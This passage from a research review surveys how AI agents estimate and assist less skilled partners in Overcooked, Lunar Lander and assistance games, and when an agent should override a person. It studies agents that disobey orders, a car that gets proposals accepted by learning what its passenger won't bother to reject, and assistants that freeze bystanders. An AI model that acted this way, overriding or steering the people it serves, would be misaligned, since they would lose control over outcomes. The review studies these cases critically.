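This is because a capability vector shows which plans a partner can't carry out, but not which of the remaining plans she'll choose. Known costs usually made one plan the best in the flat, but many plans earn nearly the same in the kitchen. A partner who can chop and carry plates may do either job while the agent does the other, so even an agent that knows she can do both may reach for the same plate. To predict which job she'll take, it would also need to know her preferences or habits, which CE-CM doesn't estimate. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest estimating capabilities and preferences together as a next step.

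This matters more when the agent is dividing tasks than when it is taking one over. If a partner can't deliver, the agent should deliver, whatever else she likes doing. But if she can do both of the remaining jobs, the agent can't tell from the vector which one to leave to her.

### People who don't follow the planner

People stray further from a planner's predictions than simulated partners do. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 episodes played by 15 people. Each person played five episodes under the limits of each of the three partner types, with the forbidden actions listed on the screen. Everyone used the same strategy for some combinations of kitchen and recipe, but strategies varied widely for others, mostly those with three ingredients.

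The basic method performed poorly because it compares each candidate vector with a single planned sequence, so it rejects the correct vector whenever the person picks a different but equally sensible route. It typically kept fewer than 10 of its 500 candidates per task and often had nothing to update its estimate with.

A second version, CE-CM-Div, plans up to 50 different sequences for each candidate and keeps the candidate if any of them comes close to what the person did. After five tasks, it had between 120 and 175 candidates to average. The table shows the share of entries each version got wrong. For comparison, the last column gives the error from assuming the player had no limits, counted from the capabilities each type lacks.

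| What the player couldn't do | Basic version | Diverse-plan version | Assuming no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Chop or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20, or 0.40 if this rules out both knives |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The diverse-plan version's error of 0.27 is clearly better than the basic version's 0.75, which is worse than tossing a coin for every entry. But the diverse-plan version barely improves on assuming that the player can do everything. That comparison is a little unfair, because the assumption can never find a missing capability, and an agent acting on it would keep assigning jobs the player can't do. Still, the diverse-plan version gets more than a quarter of entries wrong, so an agent that used it to decide which jobs to take over would often choose the wrong one.

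More variety in the plans also can't solve the problem by itself, because every extra plan gives a wrong candidate another chance to match. Tisnikar and colleagues varied how different the plans had to be and found that moderate settings worked best.

We can also learn little about real inexperience from the human data, because the players knew exactly what they couldn't do and could do everything else. The assistant they played with followed a fixed policy that assumed a fully able partner, and the researchers estimated the players' capabilities from recordings afterwards. So no one has yet shown with this method that an agent helps a person more by estimating their capabilities during play.

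### The assumption that the partner can correct the agent

CE-CM assumes that whenever the agent's intended action conflicts with the partner's plan, the partner can replace it with the right one. Every recorded sequence then reflects a plan the partner considers workable. Tisnikar and colleagues made this possible in the human study by showing players the assistant's next action and letting them replace it.

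If the person couldn't overrule the agent, the agent's mistakes would distort the evidence about her ability. Suppose the agent grabs every onion because it wrongly believes she can't handle them. She never touches an onion, which seems to confirm the agent's belief. If she can overrule the agent, she will send it elsewhere and pick up the onions herself, and the recording will show that she can handle them.

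But the assumption holds only if a weak partner knows her own limits and the agent's, plans well, and has a way to intervene. A newcomer who keeps turning the wrong way has probably misjudged her own limits. Standard Overcooked-AI also gives her no way to overrule the agent, because each player controls only one cook.

A partner who knows her limits this well also has no reason to attempt what she can't do, so CE-CM learns mainly from the jobs she leaves alone. A low-ability partner, by contrast, tries and often fails. If she gets half her onions into the pot, her true $p$ is 0.5, which a yes-or-no entry can't represent.

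### Grading ability by the difficulty of the job

Educational testing has a standard way to handle ability that comes in degrees, which Mercier, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Who knows what?*, use to study how people judge each other's knowledge. A person has competence $\theta$, a task has difficulty $d$, and the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \theta, d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - d}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

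where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much luck matters. Someone whose competence equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. After a success or a failure, an observer updates the estimate of $\theta$ by Bayes' rule.

Failure at an easy job is much stronger evidence of low ability than failure at a hard one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cook is equally likely to be weak ($\theta = -1$) or strong ($\theta = 1$), and that $\varepsilon = 1$. If she fails at an easy job ($d = -2$), the chance that she is weak rises from 50% to 99%. If she fails at a hard one ($d = 2$), it rises only to 54%. An agent that counted failures without considering difficulty would most underrate the partners who take the hardest jobs.

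People seem to reason roughly in this way. Mercier and colleagues showed participants how someone had done on one trivia question and asked them to predict the person's answers to others on the same theme. The predictions were accurate, and Bayesian updating described them better than simpler rules of thumb. In a third study, participants chose which information about a person to see, and tended to choose the most revealing. Participants already had good intuitions about which trivia questions are hard, but an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to learn what is hard for a human player. A route that is trivial for the agent may confuse a newcomer.

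### Separating ability from effort

CE-CM has no term for effort. A partner who could carry the plates but won't make the effort leaves the same record as one who can't lift them. The difference matters because encouragement may be enough for the first partner, while the second needs help.

*Collaborative decision making is grounded in representations of other people's competence* (Xiang, Vélez and Gershman, 2023) proposes that people infer competence and effort together. In its model, an observer assumes that each collaborator decides how hard to work based on the reward, both partners' competence and how hard they expect the other to work. Across three experiments with 249 participants, the model captured how people predicted whether a joint effort would succeed, chose incentives for collaborators and decided whom to recruit.

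In *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)*, Zimmerman (2025) repeated the experiment with 50 new participants. The participants watched pairs of cartoon contestants try to lift a heavy box. Each contestant tried alone for $10, then alone for $20, and then the two tried together for $20 each. Lifting the box always took the full effort of someone with strength 5, or half the effort of someone with strength 10. Before the joint attempt, participants estimated the chance that it would succeed.

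The change in reward separates effort from ability. Strength stays the same between rounds, so a contestant who fails for $10 and succeeds for $20 must have been strong enough the first time but held back. A contestant who fails twice is probably too weak to lift the box alone. One who succeeds straight away must have a strength of at least 5, but could be an average person trying hard or a strong one barely trying.

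When both contestants had failed twice, participants still gave the pair a 43% chance of lifting the box together, on average (95% confidence interval 34% to 53%). Two people with strength 3 can't lift the box separately but may be able to lift it together. This matters to an agent deciding whether to assist, because a partner with no chance alone can still contribute a good deal if the two can do the job together.

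Participants also gave pairs better odds when the contestants had done better alone. *Thinking About Collaborators* (Zimmerman, 2025) describes two simpler accounts of how contestants might choose their effort. Each contestant might expect nothing from the other and work as if alone, or expect the other's full effort and add only what is missing. The model by Xiang and colleagues predicted both results in the original data and in the replication, but neither simpler account predicted both.

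In one departure from the original, participants in the replication gave slightly lower odds to pairs in which one contestant had lifted the box twice than to pairs in which one had lifted it only for the higher reward. As Zimmerman notes, participants were also judging stick figures from outside and weren't collaborating with anyone.

An agent in a shared-reward game usually can't raise the reward to see whether its partner tries harder, but it may be able to watch what she does when the stakes rise on their own, such as during the last soup before time runs out. If her work improves sharply then, low effort probably contributed to her earlier failures.

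An agent can't identify low ability from time alone, because a partner may be slow because she is trying hard, is unskilled or is distracted. People do use time to judge effort, though. *Perceiving others’ cognitive effort through movement* (Székely and Michael, 2023) reports two online experiments with 462 adults, who judged how hard someone was thinking while deciphering a captcha. Longer times consistently led to higher ratings of effort, while the length and speed of the person's movements had no consistent effect.

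### Learning about a partner without instructions to do so

In all the methods so far, a researcher first decides what the agent should estimate. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent trained only to make soup develops a partner model, an internal representation of what its partner can do.

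The agent used a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one timestep to the next, and was trained in five small Overcooked-AI kitchens. Its partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions on each of two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving. A partner might act at almost every step when serving but only every tenth step when preparing onions. The agent couldn't see these waiting times directly. Unusually, it had an extra action that set which job its partner worked on.

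With partners it had never met, this agent earned more than a network without memory and more than one that had trained with a single partner. It also tended to give partners the job they did faster. To see what the agent's memory contained, Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a given fact from a network's internal state. At the start of an episode, the probes predicted the partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the episode went on.

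The probes did much worse on an agent that had trained with the same range of partners but couldn't choose their tasks. Its memory contained even less information about partners' speeds than the memory of the agent trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent develops a model of its partner when it can influence the partner by allocating tasks.

Finding information with a probe doesn't prove that the agent uses it. Another experiment gives better evidence that it does. Halfway through a 600-step episode, the researchers replaced a partner who was fast at handling ingredients with one who was fast at serving. The agent then moved its new partner mostly to serving, and soup production recovered.

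A further test complicates the conclusion about influence, because it suggests that knowledge about a partner may be useful even when the agent can't control the partner's job. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained "blind" agents that perceived only their own square and what they were holding. The partners worked only on ingredients, with varying amounts of random error, so the agent had no jobs to reassign. Blind agents trained with varied partners made an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. A blind agent could use knowledge about its partner to decide how much of the ingredient work to do itself.

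This reading also fits what happened in training when the researchers made the agent faster than its partners needed it to be. The agent settled on a policy that ignored their abilities. An agent that can do nearly everything itself loses little by not knowing what its partner can do, so ordinary training may reward more capable agents less for learning about weak partners. However, the evidence comes from one game with tiny kitchens, and from the best of five training runs in each kitchen. The partners also switched jobs as soon as the agent told them to, which people may not do.

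### How much a test of the partner is worth

An agent can also learn more about its partner's ability by choosing how much to help. When the two divide the work, the agent sees how the partner performs alone. When the agent assists, the result reflects both the partner's ability and the agent's help, and when it takes over, it sees none of the partner's work.

In the one-round example, suppose the partner's $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. Its expected value is 0.4, so assisting yields an expected 1.40 jobs this round, while dividing and taking over each yield 1.30. An agent that divides for one round to test the partner therefore gives up an expected 0.10 jobs compared with assisting.

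The partner has a 40% chance of passing the test. If she passes, the probability that her $p$ is 0.7 rises to 7/8, and the expected value of $p$ rises to 0.625. This is just above the 0.6 threshold, so the agent should leave the work divided. If she fails, the expected value of $p$ drops to 0.25 and the agent should assist. Later rounds are worth 1.525 after a pass and 1.325 after a failure, or $0.4 \times 1.525 + 0.6 \times 1.325 = 1.405$ on average.

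| Choice this round | Jobs done now | Expected $p$ after a success | Expected $p$ after a failure | Value of each later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide | 1.30 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1.405 |
| Assist | 1.40 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 1.40 |
| Take over | 1.30 | 0.40 (nothing seen) | 0.40 (nothing seen) | 1.40 |

An assisted round changes the estimate, but the information has no value yet because the agent should keep assisting whether the partner succeeds or fails. The test changes the decision only if the partner passes, and dividing the work then yields just 0.0125 more jobs per round than assisting. The test therefore adds an average of only 0.005 jobs to each later round, so the agent needs 20 later rounds to recover the 0.10 jobs it gave up.

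A more accurate test would make up for the reward lost to testing much sooner. If one round revealed $p$ exactly, the agent would take over from the weak partner and leave the strong one alone, earning 1.45 per round on average, and would recover that loss in two rounds. A slightly worse test would be worth nothing. If the agent mistook one failure in twenty for a success, perhaps by crediting the partner with an onion it had dropped in itself, the expected value of $p$ after an apparent pass would be 0.599, and the agent would assist whatever the result.

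These figures assume that the agent learns from only one round. If it keeps updating while it assists, it eventually reaches a different decision without running a test. Four assisted successes in a row raise the expected value of $p$ to 0.61, and the agent should start dividing the work. Two assisted failures in a row lower it to 0.16, and the agent should take over.

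## Who should decide when the partner seems to be wrong

So far, the agent has known the team's goal and doubted only its partner's ability. But the partner often knows the goal better than the agent does. If a person drops a tomato into what the agent thinks is onion soup, she may have picked up the wrong vegetable, or she may want a different soup. If the agent then starts a new pot of onion soup, it could be fixing her mistake or undoing her plan.

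### A goal that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this as a two-player game in which both sides earn the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. At each timestep, both sides earn

$$R(s, a^p, a^a; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^p$ and $a^a$ are the partner's and the agent's actions, and $\theta$ is the goal. The agent starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible goal. In the version that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use, the person moves first at each timestep, and the agent updates its probabilities before it chooses its own move. Because both earn the same reward, the person gains by making her goal clear and the agent gains by working it out.

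When the agent is unsure what its partner wants, an apparent mistake is evidence about her goal as well as her ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent thinks there is an 80% chance she wants onion soup and a 20% chance she wants tomato soup, and that she picks up the wrong vegetable 10% of the time. She picks up a tomato. The chance that she wants tomato soup and chose correctly is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and the chance that she wants onion soup and made a mistake is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. Tomato soup is now 69% likely, so the agent should help her make it. If she picks up the wrong vegetable 30% of the time, these chances become 0.14 and 0.24. Tomato soup is then only 37% likely, so the agent should continue with onion soup.

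With two possible goals, the agent should keep its first guess about her goal only if her error rate is higher than the chance that the guess was wrong (20% here). An agent that underestimates her ability will therefore misread her goal too. Conversely, an agent that is too sure that her goal is onion soup will count every tomato as a mistake and set $p$, her chance of doing her part unaided, too low.

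Real tasks usually have more than two possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistance game in which a person and an agent build structures in Minecraft, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. In tests with a simulated person and structures the agent had not seen in training, the agent itself completed about 27% of the goal.

### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked what a robot gives up by always obeying. In their model, a person orders an action in each round, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The person knows what is worth doing and the robot doesn't, but she is only noisily rational, so some of her orders are bad.

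They compared a blindly obedient robot with one that estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and takes whatever action is best on that estimate. If $o_n$ is her order in round $n$ and $a_n$ is what the robot does, its obedience and its "autonomy advantage" are

$$\mathcal{O}_n = P(a_n = o_n), \qquad \Delta_n = \mathbb{E}[R(a_n) - R(o_n)].$$

A robot can do better than its orders only by sometimes disobeying them. Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot has a correct model of the person giving the orders, and acts on the average of the preferences that are plausible given her orders, it never does worse in expectation than a robot that always obeys. Obeying every order is the best policy only if she never gives a bad one.

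In their simulations, the inferring robot eventually gained a larger advantage when the person made more errors, but it took longer to do so because it learned less about what she wanted from noisy orders.

The same pattern appears in a small example. A person wants either onions or tomatoes, and her preference stays the same in every round. The agent initially has no idea which she wants. Each round, she orders one of the two, with a fixed probability of ordering the wrong one, independent of earlier rounds. An obedient agent fetches what she has just ordered, while an inferring agent fetches what she has ordered most often so far. The table shows the inferring agent's probability of fetching the right item minus the obedient agent's.

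| Her error rate | At the 3rd order | At the 5th order | At the 51st order | Most it can ever gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

At the fifth order from a person who errs 30% of the time, the obedient agent is right 70% of the time and the inferring agent 84%. A person who errs 40% of the time could eventually gain the most from the inferring agent, but she gains the least over the first few orders. An Overcooked episode of about thirteen soups may end before the agent has learned enough to make disobeying worthwhile.

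This approach depends heavily on her errors being independent. If she keeps ordering tomatoes because she has misread the recipe, an agent that follows the majority of her orders will repeat her mistake and do no better than if it had obeyed each one.

### When the agent has the wrong model of the person

An agent can be wrong about how often its partner errs or about what she might want. Misjudging her error rate is fairly harmless in the table's example, because the majority order is the same whatever rate the agent assumes. Milli and colleagues proved a general version of this for robots that choose the preferences that make her orders most probable, without using a prior.

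A robot that uses a prior loses this protection. In the single-tomato case, a robot that estimated her error rate at 30% when it was really 10% would make onion soup whatever she picked up. It would be right 80% of the time, whereas following her would have been right 90% of the time.

Leaving her real goal off the list is worse. Suppose she wants leeks and orders them 90% of the time, but the agent considers only onions and tomatoes. The obedient agent is right 90% of the time, while the inferring agent is never right. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about could end up doing worse than obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but eventually gained the full advantage over obedience. A model with too many possible preferences is therefore much safer than one with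 too few.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of human preferences is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and works out, for each one, what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received. A robot that ignores priors should nearly always agree with a single order, because some set of preferences usually makes that order the best choice. If the robot often disagrees, its list of possible preferences is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one that inferred preferences without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. For now, they advise that robots should "err on the side of obedience".

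### A competent person whom the agent can't understand

A person may make no errors and still fail to make their goal clear to the agent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a task in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The next block must go at the side for shape A, but it can go at the side or on top for shape B.

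She wants shape A and puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is simply building, with no thought for what it will conclude, expects this move every time if she wants A and half the time if she wants B. If it gave A a probability of $b$ beforehand, it now gives it

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

When $b$ is below one-third, the result stays below one-half, and the robot finishes shape B. Her only alternative is to put the block on top, which is even stronger evidence for B. So even though she is perfectly rational, she can't stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

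The proposed remedy is a robot that expects her to choose moves partly to show it her goal. If she wanted B, she could have shown this by building upwards, so the robot concludes from a block at the side that she wants A. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that a person would act this way because the robot can help her more once it knows her goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough in games where each goal has its own move that identifies it.

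Other researchers have objected that this kind of robot depends more on its assumptions about people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it responds more readily to what people do, whether or not its assumptions are accurate, and so leaves them more control. With a low-ability partner, this responsiveness is both a benefit and a drawback, because the robot treats every block she places as a message, including those she puts in the wrong place.

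### Changing the partner's input only when it falls short

In shared autonomy, a person and an agent operate the same machine. The person gives a command, and the agent decides what the machine does. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents an agent that carries out the person's command unless it is too much worse than the best one available.

The agent learns by trial and error to estimate $Q'(s,a)$, which is how much better action $a$ is than the worst action in situation $s$. With $a^*$ as the best action, it allows every action for which

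$$Q'(s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\, Q'(s,a^*),$$

and carries out the allowed action most similar to the person's command. The tolerance $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the best action scores 10 and hers scores 5. With $\alpha = 0.6$ the bar is 4, so her command stands. With $\alpha = 0.4$ the bar is 6, so the agent replaces it with the nearest action that scores at least 6. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent always takes the best action, and at $\alpha = 1$ it never interferes.

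Reddy and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot lands a small spacecraft between two flags. Each command combines steering (left, right or off) with the main engine (on or off). If the pilot presses left with the engine off while the craft is dropping too fast, the agent can turn the engine on and still steer left. The agent can't see the flags, so it has to work out where to land from what the pilot presses.

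They first tried it with three simulated pilots, each with its own weakness.

| Pilot | Landed alone | Landed with the agent | Crashed alone | Crashed with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: repeats its last action 85% of the time | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy: acts at random 30% of the time | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Steers towards the site but never uses the main engine | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

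Without any pilot, the agent landed at the site 3% of the time and crashed 16% of the time. It could fly but didn't know where to go, so with the slow pilot the pair landed far more often than either did alone. The best tolerance was about 0.5 for the slow and noisy pilots and 0 for the pilot that never used the engine, whose commands were useful only as a hint about direction. That pilot landed 46% of the time with an agent trained with it, but at most 10% of the time with agents trained with other pilots or with none. Knowing how a partner fails therefore seems to help in deciding how much to correct it.

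Twelve people then played 30 episodes alone and 30 with the agent, in varying order, after 20 practice episodes. The researchers set $\alpha$ at 0.6 for everyone and strengthened the craft's legs, because the standard game was too hard for people. Every participant landed more often and crashed less often with the agent, and both effects were large ($F(1,11) = 165$ for landings and 260 for crashes, $p < 0.0001$ for both). The pairs landed more often than the agent alone, but also crashed more often. Participants found the agent somewhat inconsistent and thought it steadied the craft too much, which slowed its descent.

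In a second study, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at an object that only they knew. $\alpha$ was 1 while a person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the person and the agent in effect took turns. People turned the camera towards the object and then let the agent fly to the pad. Again, landings rose and crashes fell (both p-values < 0.01), though Reddy and colleagues describe the evidence from so few people as mainly anecdotal.

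### When the partner can overrule the agent

The last word can also go to the person. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, study a "centaur", a half-human, half-AI decision-maker. The agent proposes an action, and the person either lets it happen or replaces it with her own, which costs her some effort $c$. In their model she overrules the agent when

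$$V_h - Q_h(a) > c,$$

where $V_h$ is the value of the best action as she sees it and $Q_h(a)$ is the value she puts on the agent's proposal. Both may be mistaken, but they are what the agent has to plan around. Its best policy is no longer to propose what it thinks is best every time. If she would reject that, it does better to propose the best action that she will accept.

In their main example, a person asks a self-driving car to take her to a vegan restaurant because she wants to eat healthily. The direct road passes a doughnut shop, and once she is close to it she takes the wheel and stops for a doughnut, which she later regrets. A detour two timesteps longer avoids the shop. The simulated results depended on how much trouble it was for her to take over:

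- When $c$ was 0.2 or less, she overruled the car whenever they disagreed, and it couldn't help her.
- When $c$ was between about 0.2 and 0.4, she rejected the direct road but accepted the detour. The car tried the direct road in the first episodes, met with refusal, and then switched.
- When $c$ was higher still, she let the car drive straight past the doughnuts.

In the last case, the partner disagreed with the car but put up with it, so an agent that can be overruled can't treat silence as agreement. This weakens Tisnikar and colleagues' method for estimating capabilities, which assumes that a partner always corrects a plan she thinks is wrong.

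The arrangement also protects her from an agent that is wrong. In a second simulated task by Çelikok and colleagues, the pair collects food and repairs a shelter, and one side overestimates how often moves fail. When the person had the wrong model, the agent worked out her beliefs within about 10 of the 100 timesteps and got her to accept some better moves. When the agent had the wrong model, it learned from her overrides and performed about as well as she did. An agent that had the wrong model and ignored her views kept proposing bad moves and performed very badly.

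Persuading the partner sometimes takes more time than it saves. Suppose the pair controls a rover that collects good rocks. The agent knows that the rover's sensor works from a distance, but the partner thinks it doesn't, so she will veto picking up any rock that the rover hasn't measured from close by. The agent could measure the same rock repeatedly until she was convinced, but that might take longer than visiting every rock to measure it up close.

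All of these people were simulated. The method is somewhat uncomfortable because the car gets its proposals accepted by learning which ones she won't bother to reject. That helps someone who would regret the doughnut, but if the car were wrong about her preferences and she simply liked doughnuts, it would steer her in the same way.

### Keeping the partner able to influence the outcome

An agent can also avoid guessing the partner's goal and instead try to maximise the partner's empowerment, meaning their influence over events. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry her. An agent that maximises her empowerment clears the path, which this report counts as assisting rather than taking over.

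In a simple world, Du and colleagues measure empowerment as the logarithm of the number of different states she could bring about. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version based on what she actually tends to do:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_p, \pi_a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^p;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

$\pi_p$ and $\pi_a$ are the partner's and the agent's policies, and $s^+$ is a later state. The mutual information $I$ measures how much her current action $a_t^p$ reveals about that state, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives less weight to the distant future. If she is walled in and every move leaves her where she was, $I$ is zero. If she is equally likely to make any of four moves and each leads somewhere different, $I$ is 2 bits.

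Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in a small grid, where blocks surrounded a simulated person and only the agent could move them. When the inferring agent had two candidate goals and one was correct, it got her to her goal in all 100 trials. It succeeded in 55% of trials when neither candidate was correct, and in 50% when it considered every square a possible goal. It failed when it put a block on the square she wanted. She then stood beside the block and waited, so the agent learned nothing new. The empowerment agent always succeeded, but she needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the inferring agent had the correct goal as one of its two candidates.

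Myers and colleagues then moved to Overcooked, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. The table gives average rewards.

| Layout | Empowerment, their version | Inferring the reward | Empowerment, version by Du and colleagues | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

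Their version scored highest in every layout, but the scores for random play make this less impressive. In Cramped Room, an agent acting at random reached three-quarters of the best score, so the simulated partner probably made most of the soups. If a soup earned the usual 20 points, the winning score in Coordination Ring amounts to less than half a soup per episode.

In Coordination Ring, the agent waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one of its own, although another pot was nearly full. It was following her lead, which is a good policy if she has a reason to prefer the empty pot but a poor one if she hasn't noticed the fuller one. An agent like this is also unlikely to take over from a partner who nearly always fails, even when taking over would produce the most soup, because she would then have no influence over the job.

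Myers and colleagues prove that more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for the partner's average reward across possible goals, provided that she could have any of a very wide range of goals, could eventually reach every state, and looks far enough ahead. Because the guarantee applies only to the average, it doesn't ensure that a particular person will earn more reward for the goal she actually has.

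The cook may also want something that leaves her with fewer options. Myers and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They point out that a family that has a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having one. Similarly, the cook wants soup, even though she can't make anything else in the pot once the third onion is in and it is cooking.

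### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent that protects one person's influence can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then measured whether the bystander had less influence over events than with an assistant that acted at random.

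The assistants reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on their abilities and objectives. The rate was highest for assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three timesteps. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment could freeze the bystander in the same way but reduced the bystander's influence in only 27% of layouts, probably because they already expected the bystander to move about.

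The user and the bystander were both simple path-planning programs, and neither adapted to the assistant. Still, the same thing could happen in a kitchen with two people, where an agent that helps the better cook may learn to keep the clumsy one out of the way.

Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less.

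### The case for and against overriding

The argument for overriding a mistaken partner is that she cares more about reaching her goal than about reaching it her own way. Someone about to crash the lander would want the agent to step in, wherever she meant to land. Milli and colleagues add the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual mode, where obeying the child would serve nobody's preferences.

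One argument against letting the agent override the person is that the agent's confidence comes from the same model that may be wrong. A mistaken override can also cut off the evidence that would have exposed the mistake, as when the block landed on the square the person wanted. Reddy and colleagues point out that people steer by watching what their commands do, so an agent that keeps ignoring those commands makes the next ones worse. Over longer periods, people may also lose skills they no longer use.

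The two sides disagree most about commands that make no sense for any goal the agent has considered. These commands seem safest to override because doing so would harm none of those goals, but the agent would also see such commands if the partner's real goal were one it had not considered.

Repetition can help the agent tell a slip from a goal missing from its list. Suppose the agent gives a 5% chance that its partner's goal is missing, and she slips 10% of the time. She then does something that fits none of the listed goals. If every slip looked like this, the chance that her goal is missing would rise only to 32%, so the agent has grounds to hold back or correct her. If she does the same thing again, the chance rises to 81%, and the agent should let her.

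This works only if her slips are independent of each other. A newcomer who has confused two keys will press the wrong one repeatedly, and the agent can't tell her apart from someone with an unknown goal. In a kitchen, the agent can give way to her, because a misplaced onion delays the team by a few timesteps. It can't give way when the lander is about to hit the ground, but it doesn't need to know her goal then, because a crash is bad whichever landing site she has in mind.

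## How agents are trained to work with less skilled partners

An agent can learn to deal with a weak partner without calculating $p$ or reasoning about goals. In most experiments, researchers have the agent play many episodes with various partners and reinforce behaviour that raises the team's score. How it later treats a weak partner depends largely on which partners it trained with.

### Practising only with equals

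In self-play, an agent practises only with copies of itself. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues measured how well this prepares an agent to play with people. They recorded pairs of people playing in each of their five kitchens, divided the recordings into two sets, and trained a network on each set to imitate the players. Some agents practised with one of these networks, and the other stood in for a new person in the tests.

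The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply with the stand-in. They struggled even to match the practice imitation's score with that same partner.

Some of this fall was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker player. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the stand-in, to estimate the highest score any agent could reach with that partner. This pair scored less than two self-play agents did together. Self-play agents paired with the stand-in scored far less still, because they had practised with copies of themselves.

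The loss in the one-round example splits in the same way. With a partner as good as the agent ($p = 0.9$), dividing yields 1.8 jobs a round, against 1.65 for assisting and 1.3 for taking over. An agent that practises only with such partners learns to divide. If it then meets a partner with $p = 0.1$, the best possible result is 1.3, an unavoidable loss of 0.5. If the agent keeps dividing, the team gets only 1.0, an avoidable loss of another 0.3.

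Carroll and colleagues also tried population-based training, in which three agents practised with one another and altered copies of the best agent replaced the worst. These agents had much the same trouble with the stand-in, which isn't surprising because the procedure removes weak partners during training.

A planning agent also did badly. It worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, then replanned based on what its partner had done. Much of its poor performance seemed to come from planning for efficient movement, when people play far more slowly. Replanning let it recover when its partner departed from the plan, but each new plan again assumed perfect play.

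Agents that practised with the imitation of human play did much better. But in most kitchens, an agent that started out with a competent imitation never learned to cook well, because it could collect the shared reward while the imitation did the work. Carroll and colleagues therefore started by training the agent with a copy of itself, then gradually replaced the copy with the imitation.

Sixty people then each played with one of three kinds of agent. The agents trained on human play scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agents (p = 0.01). They scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents would carry soup along only one route, and people could learn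 to stay out of the way.

The result is also somewhat fragile. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 recordings, many from people who mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When these were included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring human pairs, so the imitations were not trained on the poorest players. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary players than about weak ones.

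### Skill at the game and skill at helping

Tylkin, Radanovic and Parkes (2021), in *Learning Robust Helpful Behaviors in Two-Player Cooperative Atari Environments*, trained agents to help a weaker partner. They used a version of Space Invaders in which two players share one score. They trained a single network to control both players and saved copies of it at four stages, from novice to expert. By changing the rewards, they also made two medium-skill agents, one that tended to stay close to its partner and one that tended to keep its distance.

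Each helper practised with one frozen partner until the helper stopped improving, so it learned an approximate best response to that partner. A "brief" helper practised only for as many episodes as its medium-skill partner had needed to reach medium skill. The table gives average joint scores.

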